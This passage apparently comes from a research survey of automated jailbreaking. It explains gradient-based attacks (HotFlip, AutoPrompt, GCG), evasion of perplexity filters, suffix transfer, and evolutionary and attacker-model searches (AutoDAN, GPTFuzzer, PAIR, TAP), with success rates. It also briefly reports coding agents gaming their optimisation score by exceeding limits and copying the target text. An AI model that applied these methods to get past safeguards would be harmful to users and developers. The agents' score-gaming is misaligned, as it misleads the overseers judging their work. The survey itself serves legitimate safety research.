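The more useful finding was that refusal depends most on the first words of a reply. Prefix injection supplies those words, refusal suppression rules out the usual refusal phrases, and personas like DAN and AIM put a label in front of every unsafe answer. Simply asking for a compliant opening worked only 22% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3. But a compliant opening gives a program a specific target, because anyone with the model's weights can calculate the probability that a reply will begin with certain words. It is much harder to calculate in advance whether the model will give a harmful answer. In 2025, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* described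 competing-objectives attacks in general as a search for the prompt that makes a chosen output most probable.

The other finding was that combining simple tricks in one prompt made it succeed more often. On GPT-4, the compliant opening, the rules against refusing and Base64 alone succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests. If they worked independently, trying each in turn would succeed on about 62%. A single prompt with all three succeeded on 56%, so combining them mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. On Claude v1.3, the same calculation gives 47%, but the combined prompt succeeded on 66%, even though the compliant opening never succeeded alone.

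Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured the effect more carefully by splitting four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and instructions on how to answer. They tested every combination on three small open-weight models. On average, the models complied with 13.9% of the harmful requests when asked plainly. The persona alone raised this to 17.7%, the scenario alone to 19.3% and the instructions alone to 26.4%. If these gains added up, the full prompt would reach about 36%. It reached 80.2%, and the scenario and instructions together reached 65.8% without the persona. A language model judged the responses, without a representative human check, but the gap between the expected 36% and the measured 80.2% is very large. The results also fit Yu and colleagues' finding that renaming AIM's character made little difference.

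People attacking models seem to know that combining techniques helps. In the contest that *Guarding the Guardrails* analyses, most attempts combined several techniques, and role-play was the most common one.

But most combinations of tricks don't help. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, had a language model rewrite 520 harmful requests using 12 simple tricks, then applied the tricks in all 132 ordered pairs. Depending on the model, only 5–14% of the pairs left both tricks intact and did better than either one alone. Scrambling the characters first usually removed all trace of one of the tricks. Similarly, in 2023, the combinations that did so well on GPT-4 succeeded on at most 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it had trouble with Base64. In the 2026 study, fiction was the strongest single trick and improved weaker ones, but these pairs generally did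 worse than fiction alone.

No pair of jailbreaks worked better than both of its parts on all three models that Bugnot and colleagues tested. Someone looking for a good combination therefore has to try many on the particular model, which a program can do much faster than a person.

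## How do gradient-based methods generate a prompt, and what did they take from people?

An attacker can use a program to search for a prompt that makes a model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". The program starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to guess which swaps will help. Researchers developed this technique between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, for purposes unrelated to refusal.

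### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, set out to fool a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four categories. A quantity called the loss, J, measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, so the attacker looks for the change of character that raises J the most. Testing every possible change would mean running the classifier once for each. HotFlip estimates all of them together. It represents each character as a list of numbers with a 1 in the place for that letter and 0 everywhere else. Replacing letter a with letter b moves the 1, and the estimated change in the loss is

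∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

One run of the classifier and one gradient calculation give these derivatives for every letter at every position. The estimate is rough because it assumes the loss changes linearly, and swapping a letter is a large change.

In an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing a single letter in a story about the South African township of Soweto made a classifier label it science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. By altering at most a tenth of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, while human readers' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Replacing whole words was harder. When the researchers allowed only replacements that kept a film review's meaning, they found just 41 successful changes, for 2% of the reviews they tried.

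HotFlip needs a new search for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short string that would work on any text. They chose each word swap using gradients averaged over a batch of examples, so that it would help across the whole batch. Three added words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another experiment they averaged the gradients of two models, and the words they found also worked on a third model that they hadn't used in the search.

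They also attacked OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. They wrote thirty racist sentences by hand and searched for a string that made those sentences more probable. When that string was placed before a harmless opening, GPT-2 wrote racist text of its own. A string found on the smallest version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. By 2019, researchers could already optimise one string for many inputs and several models, aim it at a chosen kind of output, and transfer it to another model.

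*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used fill-in-the-blank questions to test what models learn in pretraining, not to attack them. Writing good questions by hand was slow, and a badly worded one could understate what a model had learned. AutoPrompt adds a few extra tokens to each question and improves them in two stages. It first uses gradients to estimate which replacements for one token would work best, and makes a shortlist. Because the estimate is rough, it then runs the model with each replacement on the shortlist and keeps the best.

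Using the resulting prompt, a model called RoBERTa classified film reviews correctly 91.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% using a prompt the researchers had written. The generated prompt consisted mostly of unrelated words. Two years before ChatGPT, a program had therefore produced a more effective prompt than people had, though the task was harmless and the comparison included only one hand-written prompt.

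### Early failures against chatbots

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether such methods could make a chatbot produce toxic language. They used two recent optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, to choose up to 30 tokens that would make the model output a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. In the easier of two set-ups, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no chat training. On Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot made by training Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT's responses, ARCA succeeded only 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

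The optimisers' poor results on Vicuna could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the optimisers were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test problems with known solutions. They tried huge numbers of strings on GPT-2 until one produced a rare token, then tested whether each optimiser could find any string that did the same. ARCA solved 11% of these problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since an optimiser this weak fails on most problems known to be solvable, its failure to break a chatbot can't show that the chatbot is safe.

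Some chatbots accept pictures, and a program can adjust a pixel's brightness by any small amount, whereas it can only replace one token with another. Attacks through pictures succeeded every time, which gave Carlini and colleagues another reason for doubt. They conjectured that a better optimiser for text would break chatbots as well.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented such an optimiser, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Carlini and Nasr were among the authors. GCG leaves the user's request as it is and adds an adversarial suffix, usually of 20 tokens, which starts out as a row of exclamation marks. The target is an affirmative opening that repeats the request, in the form "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. If x is the whole prompt and t₁ to t_H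 are the tokens of the target, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σ log p(t_i | x, t₁, …, t_(i−1)).

The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin its response with the target, and it rises as the target becomes less likely. The loss measures only this opening, so GCG depends on the model continuing with an answer after an affirmative opening.

At each step, the program computes gradients and uses them to list the 256 most promising replacements for each token in the suffix, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of them at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. It typically runs for 500 steps.

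An example with invented numbers shows one step. Suppose the user asks for a poem, the target is the three-token phrase "Here you go", and the suffix is two exclamation marks. The model gives the three target tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8, each assuming the earlier ones have appeared. Their product is 0.008, so the loss is −ln 0.008 ≈ 4.83. The shortlist has two replacements for each exclamation mark, and the program tests three of the four.

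| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Exact probability of target | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token to "lamp" | −1.9 | 0.0060 | 5.12 |
| Second token to "verse" | −1.5 | 0.0125 | 4.38 |
| First token to "reply" | −1.2 | 0.0200 | 3.91 |
| Second token to "river" | −0.7 | not tested | not tested |

The gradient favours "lamp", but the exact test shows that "lamp" makes the target less likely. The program chooses "reply", which makes the target two and a half times as likely as before.

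AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, except that it chooses in advance which position to change. If it had chosen the second position here, it would have settled for "verse". This difference had a large effect on hard tasks. When the goal was to make a model output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%.

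To make one suffix work for many requests, GCG adds up the losses and gradients for 25 training requests, each with its own target opening. It begins with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. It can also add up losses from several models, with the aim of producing suffixes that transfer. On Llama 2, a single suffix obtained answers to 84% of 100 new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

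GCG changed so little that Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had done this before. They suspect that researchers were still thinking about classifiers. Fooling a classifier with gibberish proves little, so earlier attacks had to preserve a text's meaning, as HotFlip's word swaps did. But a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer has failed even if the prompt looks odd.

### What came from hand-written jailbreaks

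The optimiser came from the older research, but its target, a reply that opens affirmatively, came partly from people writing jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues describe this approach as already familiar in manual jailbreaking, and cite Wei and colleagues' study of prompts that tell a model how to begin its reply.

They also cite Carlini and colleagues, who targeted the start of the reply for a more practical reason: it is much easier to compute a score for the start than for the whole reply. Carlini and colleagues targeted toxic phrases, and they mention role-play jailbreaks only to contrast them with their own attacks. So there were two reasons to target the first few words, but the choice of words that signal agreement came from the hand-written prompts.

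Zou and colleagues then adapted the idea. If the target is only "Sure", a suffix can succeed with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, so they made the target repeat the request as well.

AutoPrompt's results suggest how much this target mattered. Zou and colleagues gave it the same affirmative target as GCG, and it obtained answers to 95% of individual requests on Vicuna, nearly matching GCG's 99%. An optimiser from 2020 was therefore enough to break the chatbot that ARCA had failed to break a month earlier. The tests differed, since Carlini and colleagues required a particular toxic phrase and Zou and colleagues accepted any attempt to comply. But the affirmative target made the easier test possible, because the attacker could leave the model to write the harmful text instead of specifying it. Llama 2 was harder to break, and the better optimiser also mattered there.

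Wang and Qi (2025) later refined the target in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* by giving more weight to the target tokens that the model found least likely. These tended to be words like "Sure" and "Step" that set the format of an answer. They also penalised the word "I", because most refusals contain it. On Llama 2, success rose from 66.0% with GCG to 99.5%, and the average search took 41 steps instead of 534. The penalty resembles the rules against refusal phrases in hand-written jailbreaks, though Wang and Qi based it on a list of common refusals.

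The affirmative target is also useful for prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to make AI agents carry out actions such as sending an email. In a small comparison, targeting a sentence in which the agent agreed to carry out the action worked better than targeting the exact command it would issue.

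### Asking for "Sure" and optimising for it

People could already ask for an affirmative opening. Zou and colleagues compared that approach with optimised suffixes on commercial chatbots whose weights they did not have. They made two suffixes using versions of Vicuna and a third using Vicuna and another open-weight model, Guanaco, then tried them on 388 new requests. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

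| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
| Any of these suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

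Simply asking for the opening barely helped, while the suffixes together succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4. The suffixes had an advantage in this comparison because the last row allows up to four attempts per request, while the instruction had only one. But the best single suffix still reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4.

The instruction is also a weak example of a hand-written jailbreak. The AIM persona had succeeded on 86% of the unseen requests Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4. The requests and the judging differed, but these figures give no reason to think that GCG beat the best hand-written prompts of the time on GPT-4.

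The suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues point out that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, so a suffix made for Vicuna was more likely to work on OpenAI's models. They also noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen requests before they reached the model.

When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each refused request, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and nearly all of them then worked. For Claude 2, the researchers obtained one of their examples by first playing a word game that substituted other terms for the sensitive ones. They do not report how often the reworded requests would have worked without a suffix, so it isn't clear how much of this success was due to the suffixes.

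### Perplexity filters

Most GCG suffixes look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect, although some contain readable phrases. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) built a filter that rejected any prompt whose perplexity was above the highest among the plain requests in Zou and colleagues' test set. At most 1% of GCG's prompts got through. A stricter version checked ten tokens at a time, so that a long, fluent request could not hide a short string of nonsense. But the two versions also rejected about 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively, which Jain and colleagues thought was too many to use a filter alone.

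An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes with low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this by minimising

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity,

where α sets how much fluency counts. At α = 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the simple filter, but only 20% passed the stricter one, and they worked about as well as no suffix at all. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped. These suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average, and 32% of them passed the stricter filter. With pictures, an attacker can usually satisfy both aims at once, so the researchers suggested that filtering might be a stronger defence for text than it had been for images.

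Better optimisers soon weakened the hope that perplexity filters would catch machine-generated suffixes. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reduces defence to stopping a model from writing the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary suffixes from natural prompts, but suffixes optimised against the filter had lower perplexity than the natural prompts. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) have a median perplexity of 23, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than GCG's. *GASP* (2024) describes a model trained to write suffixes that are fluent from the start.

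Perplexity filters can also flag ordinary text by mistake. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. In tests with another optimiser, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that the attack raised a text's average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples, and that perplexity varied too much between the original texts for any threshold to work well. A filter is still an easy way to stop attackers who use GCG unmodified, but it does little against those who plan for it.

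### Cost and overfitting

GCG needs a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues estimated that a standard attack takes 513,000 model evaluations, which matches testing 512 candidates at each of 500 steps on two models, plus the gradient calculations. This is five or six orders of magnitude more than a typical attack on an image classifier. On a modern data-centre chip, Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to optimise an injection for one task and 22 hours to optimise one for many tasks. A method in which a language model wrote the injections took 0.6 and 2.4 hours respectively, and succeeded about twice as often on the same small model.

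Hofer and colleagues also tested whether the gradients were helping by replacing the gradient shortlist with random swaps and keeping everything else the same. Random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and gradients about 25%. This suggests that most of the progress in this setting came from testing many candidates exactly, which is the slowest step. The comparison covered one model and half of the tasks, so it doesn't show that random swaps are better.

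Running the search for longer can make a suffix worse. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four models, its success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, while the loss on the original four kept falling slowly. The suffix was overfitting, which means it came to exploit peculiarities of those four models. A low loss doesn't guarantee success even on the original models, since a model can output "Sure" and then a useless answer.

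Having the weights doesn't make every model easy to break. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested GCG directly on two open-weight models, with 100 requests each. GCG succeeded on 77% of requests with Mistral and 5% with Llama 3. The paper attributes the lower rate to Llama 3's stronger safety training.

### Do the suffixes transfer?

Transfer was GCG's most alarming result, because it exposed commercial models to attack even though their weights are secret. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer more widely. They ran GCG three times on each combination of models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues, then tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They used a trained classifier to judge the responses and counted only the increase in success rate over plain requests.

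The suffixes worked on only some models. On three models that had learned safety from human or AI preferences, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average improvement was zero. Suffixes made for either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not work on the other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4.

Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Vicuna is one of these, so Zou and colleagues had made their transferable suffixes on an unusually weak kind of model. Results also varied greatly between runs. Of three suffixes optimised on both sizes of Llama 2, two obtained no harmful answers even from those two models. Meade and colleagues do not deny that transferable suffixes exist, but they argue that GCG doesn't find them reliably and that papers should report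 how many runs they needed.

Later studies mostly agree that transfer happens but is hard to predict. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG prompts succeeded 17% of the time on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5, compared with 9% on Llama 2. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that success depends on the model, the request and the suffix, and that suffixes transfer more easily from a better-defended model to a weaker one than the other way round.

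For *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), a study of how suffixes act inside the model, researchers optimised 1,200 suffixes on a small Google model, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on at least 2% of these, so they generalised somewhat, but their strength varied widely. Someone who generates many suffixes and keeps the best can therefore get much better results than a typical run would suggest.

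Transfer to recent commercial models looks weak. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tested them on other models. The injections succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like jailbreaks, these injections transferred better between closely related models.

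### Models that write suffixes

One way to reduce the computation is to train a model on the results of earlier searches. GCG discards every candidate except the best at each step, although many of the others also work. Liao and Sun's *AmpleGCG* (2024) collects the successful candidates and trains a language model on them to produce a suffix for any request. Generating a new suffix then takes seconds and requires no gradients.

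Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, improved the generator by training it on about a hundred times as many examples, selected by a stricter judge. With 100 suffixes per request, it obtained at least one harmful answer from Llama 2 for 90% of requests, compared with 81% for the original. It also worked better when the researchers started from a model pretrained on ordinary text than when they trained one from scratch, which is surprising because the generator's output is gibberish. They suggest that pretraining helps the generator identify the kind of request and match the suffix to it.

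The generator did less well on models it had not been trained to attack. With 200 tries per request, it succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 12% to GPT-4 and 18% to GPT-4o. When the researchers added "Sure, here is" by hand after the suffix, success on GPT-4 rose to 22%, from 6 requests out of 50 to 11. This is weak evidence that the hand-written trick still helps, because the gain is only five requests and the same addition slightly reduced success on GPT-4o-mini.

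Kumar and colleagues explain gibberish suffixes as mismatched generalization, since safety training contains very little gibberish. But the loss used to find those suffixes came from prefix injection, which Wei and colleagues had explained by competing objectives. GCG seems to exploit both weaknesses by using text unlike anything in the safety training to make the model start complying.

### AI agents that design the optimiser

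By 2026, researchers had published more than 30 successors to GCG, and AI agents had begun to improve on them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of 33 existing attack methods, their scores and a fixed amount of computation. An agent proposed a new optimiser, wrote the code, tested it, looked at the results and tried again, for about 100 rounds. The agents wrote the programs that search for adversarial prompts, rather than the prompts themselves.

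The new optimisers beat every existing method in the comparison. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety, the best one succeeded on 80% of new requests, while the best earlier method reached 48%. In another experiment, the agents designed optimisers to force models to output random tokens. These optimisers then succeeded 100% of the time at prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist it, although the agents had not practised on that model or on prompt injection. The best earlier method, with carefully tuned settings, reached 82%.

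Random tokens have no meaning, so this practice made no use of affirmative openings or anything else from hand-written jailbreaks. The agents took much more from the researchers who had designed earlier optimisers. Most of their progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting the settings, and their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 2.12 when given only GCG and internet access, and 0.12 when given the full library.

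The agents also looked for shortcuts. After running out of real improvements, one lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and tried many random starting points to get a better score, but this did not help on new targets. Another copied the target text into the starting string. A person still had to check whether a lower loss meant a better optimiser. The optimisers also need the target model's gradients, so an attacker can run them directly only on models with available weights.

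## How do search methods build on human-written prompts?

GCG searches for strings that no person would write, which is partly why a perplexity filter can catch them. Other methods start from human work. Some take an existing jailbreak and vary its wording or add to it. Others use strategies that people devised, such as role-play, and have an attacker model write the text. A good way to measure the human contribution is to remove it, rerun the same search and see how much the success rate falls. Published experiments rarely do exactly that, but several come close.

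### Mutation and selection

Most methods that reuse the text of human-written prompts use an evolutionary search. The program keeps a set of prompts, called the population, and scores each one. It makes new prompts by mutation, which rewrites one prompt, or by crossover, which combines two. It then keeps the prompts with the best scores and repeats the process.

In an invented example, a developer has trained a cooking assistant to decline requests for poetry, and a user wants four lines about soup. People have already written two templates that sometimes work. Template A asks for a verse to print on a menu, and template B sets the request in a school play where a cook recites. In each round, a search program sends each prompt ten times, counts the replies that contain a poem, and keeps the two prompts with the highest counts.

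| Round | Prompt | Origin | Poems in ten replies | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, the menu | A person | 2 | Yes |
| Start | B, the school play | A person | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | A, shortened | Mutation | 0 | No |
| 1 | A and B combined: the cook reads the menu on stage | Crossover | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | The combination, reworded | Mutation | 3 | No |
| 2 | The combination, with a longer description of the scene | Mutation | 7 | Yes |

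After two rounds and 60 replies, the best prompt works seven times in ten, up from two in ten. None of the changes took any insight, but the program had to try four variants to find two good ones. The idea of putting the poem in a performance came from template B, the lower-scoring of the two seeds, which dropped out after the first round.

The scores are also noisy. A prompt that really works 20% of the time will produce at least four poems in ten replies about 12% of the time. When a search picks the best of many small samples, the winners' scores therefore tend to be too high, so researchers need to test those prompts again on new requests.

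### AutoDAN: a search that starts from DAN

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a hand-written DAN prompt, which a language model rewrites many times to create the first population. It then scores each prompt as GCG does, by the log probability that the target model will begin its reply with an affirmative opening. The goal of getting an affirmative opening also came partly from hand-written jailbreaks. AutoDAN needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

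In each round, the best prompts survive unchanged. The program picks parents for the rest at random, choosing prompt i, which has score S_i, with probability

P(i) = e^(S_i) / Σ e^(S_j).

Since each score is the log of a probability, a prompt that makes the affirmative opening twice as likely is also twice as likely to become a parent. The program swaps sentences between parents, and a language model rewrites some of the results. The program also scores each word by averaging the scores of the prompts that contain it and smoothing the result with the word's score from the previous round. It then replaces words elsewhere with higher-scoring near-synonyms. The search stops when the target's reply contains no refusal phrases or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

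On Llama 2, the original DAN prompt succeeded on 2% of 520 requests, GCG on 45% and AutoDAN on 61%. A response counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. AutoDAN's prompts were less fluent than DAN, with an average perplexity of 54 compared with 23, but more fluent than GCG's, which averaged more than 1,000. A perplexity filter did not reduce AutoDAN's success rate.

To test what DAN contributed, Liu and colleagues ran a simpler version of the search from a different starting prompt of similar length. The search succeeded on 27% of requests when it started from that prompt and 42% when it started from DAN. DAN alone succeeded on only 2%, so most of the success came from the search, but starting from DAN added 15 percentage points and made the search slightly faster. When they tried the prompts on GPT-3.5, starting from DAN raised the success rate from 30% to 45%.

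The comparison probably understates the human contribution. The prompt that replaced DAN dropped its persona but was still written by hand, and it told the model to act as an assistant that responds to every question.

The simpler search also did slightly worse than GCG on Llama 2, even when it started from DAN. AutoDAN overtook GCG only after rewriting by a language model replaced plain synonym swaps, which raised success from 42% to 56%. This change helped about as much as starting from DAN did. The word-level search added the last five percentage points.

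AutoDAN's prompts transferred better than GCG's between some models. AutoDAN prompts optimised on Llama 2 succeeded on 73% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 14% for GCG's. The researchers suggest that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share, while gradient-based optimisation fits prompts to the quirks of one model. Some of the transfer may come from the seed prompt, since the unmodified DAN prompt worked on 34% of requests to Vicuna. AutoDAN prompts optimised on Vicuna worked on only 6% of requests to Llama 2.

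### GPTFuzzer: many seeds and a budget

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps any that cause a crash or other new behaviour. The researchers had noticed that a template blocked by an update to GPT-3.5 worked again once they added text at the beginning, so they automated that kind of change.

GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 templates that people had posted online. It picks one and has ChatGPT write a new template in the same style, combine the original with another, add text at the beginning, shorten it or rephrase it. The program then inserts a question into the result, sends the prompt to the target and has a trained classifier judge the reply. If the template works, the program adds it to the pool. This method doesn't require the target's weights or token probabilities.

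It does need a way to decide which template to alter next. Always choosing the most successful one would waste the others, while choosing at random would waste queries on hopeless ones. A standard compromise scores each template as

r + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is its average success so far, n is how often the program has chosen it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the value of exploring. Suppose c is 0.5 and N is 8. A template with an average success of 0.4 after five tries scores about 0.82. One with an average of 0.3 after a single try scores about 1.02, so the program chooses the less-tested one. GPTFuzzer applies this rule to a family tree of templates, sometimes stops at an older ancestor instead of its newest descendant, and reduces the reward for long lines of descent. On Llama 2, its best template then answered 60% of 100 questions, compared with 55% under the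 standard rule and 37% when it chose templates at random.

Human-written templates worked without changes on the easier models. The best one got answers to 99 of the 100 questions on both ChatGPT and Vicuna. On Llama 2, the best one got answers to only 20, and none of the 77 templates worked for 46 of the questions. The researchers then used a program to vary these templates. In one test, they gave it up to 500 queries for each of those 46 questions. In another, they gave it 50,000 queries to find templates that worked across all 100 questions.

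| Starting templates | Resistant questions answered, out of 46 | Average queries per question | Best template, all questions | Best five together, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| All that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Only those that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Good seeds greatly improved the results when the search budget was small. When it was large, templates that had failed on every question did about as well as the strongest five. The failed templates presumably still contained useful ideas that needed different wording, which is also how Yu and colleagues interpret the result. The experiment shows that a hand-written seed can be useful even if it doesn't work on its own. It doesn't show that the search could do without hand-written seeds, because people wrote all of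 them.

The number of seeds may matter more than their strength. Only three templates had failed on every question with ChatGPT, and from those three the program produced a template that got ChatGPT to answer all 100. Only one template had failed on every question with Vicuna, and its best descendant got answers to about 40%, although Vicuna is generally the easier target. With a single seed, the program had no other template to combine it with until it had made successful variants.

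Testing the variants was as important as making them. For comparison, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times without feedback on whether the results worked. The rewritten templates did about as well as the hand-written ones, and together got answers to fewer than 20% of questions on the Llama 2 models. GPTFuzzer's five best templates got answers to about 80% on the largest of those models.

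The researchers acknowledge that the method's templates tend to share expressions and structures with the ones they were derived from, and that the method has difficulty finding new kinds of attack.

### A hand-written template with a searched suffix

An attacker can also keep the human text fixed and search for something to add to it. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) wrote a template that demands an affirmative opening, sets rules against refusing and claims that the whole exercise is fictional. These tricks are familiar from hand-written jailbreaks, but the researchers added the rules one at a time and checked how each affected the probability that GPT-3.5 would begin its reply with "Sure". They still worked by trial and error, but they could measure progress before the model gave any forbidden answer.

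A program then adds a suffix of 25 tokens after the request. At each step it changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more likely. It can take up to 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times. This search is much cruder than GCG's, but it needs no gradients, so it worked on OpenAI models that returned token probabilities. For difficult requests, the program starts from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

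The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests that succeeded. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only the highest score counted as a success.

| Model | Template | Template alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Standard | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Standard | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | Standard | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | 28 | 96 |
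| GPT-4o | Rewritten for this model | 72 | 100 |
| R2D2 | Standard | 8 | 12 |
| R2D2 | Built around an example | 90 | 100 |

On the Llama models, the template did not work until the program added a suffix. Random search from scratch succeeded on only 50% of requests on Llama 2, and starting the search from suffixes found for easier requests raised this to 100%. On GPT-3.5, the template alone succeeded on every request, so no search was needed.

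Search adds little when the hand-written template doesn't suit the model, as results on R2D2 and GPT-4o show. Researchers had trained R2D2 to resist GCG, and it had learned to refuse prompts that consist of a request followed by a suffix. Searching for a better suffix barely helped, but a template with a different structure succeeded 90% of the time without any search. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely, and adding a search did little. A version rewritten by hand, again using token probabilities as a guide, reached a 72% success rate.

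A local search like this one makes small changes, so it can't easily move away from a prompt structure that the model has learned to reject. On these two models, a person had to change the structure. The search also had far more attempts than the template, since it could test thousands of suffixes for each request.

Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run the search on Claude models because the models did not return token probabilities. But Anthropic's interface let developers write the first words of Claude's reply. The researchers used the template as the prompt, started the reply with the affirmative opening, and succeeded on every request with models from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 2.1 took up to 100 attempts, and the judge wrongly counted about 20% of its replies as successes.

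### Attacker models that inherit strategies

People can describe a tactic and have a language model apply it, instead of passing on a finished prompt. The best-known example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the exchange and tries again. Humans contribute through the attacker's instructions, which suggest approaches such as role-play. One participant in the *Don't Listen To Me* user study had run a similar loop by hand.

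When PAIR succeeds, it usually needs fewer than 20 queries, while GPTFuzzer may use thousands. PAIR needs fewer because its attacker model can use a refusal to revise the next prompt, whereas random mutation doesn't take into account why the previous prompt failed. But according to Ahmed and colleagues, repeated revisions often drift from the original goal, so the target may end up answering a different, more innocent question.

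PAIR can be combined with GCG by adding a GCG suffix to each of PAIR's prompts and recalculating the suffix every round. On Llama 3, this raised the success rate from 58.4% with PAIR alone to 91.6%. However, the attacker must be able to compute the model's gradients, so the combination loses one of PAIR's main advantages, which is that it works without them.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), from Mehrotra and colleagues, extends PAIR by following several revisions at once. The attacker model writes multiple versions of a prompt, a judge model discards the unpromising ones, and the attacker writes new versions of the rest. The extra searching takes many more model calls and doesn't always help. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAP succeeded on 66% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 53% for PAIR, but used 683 model calls per request to PAIR's 27. On the 70-billion-parameter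 Llama 3.1, both reached 60%, though TAP used 29 times as many calls.

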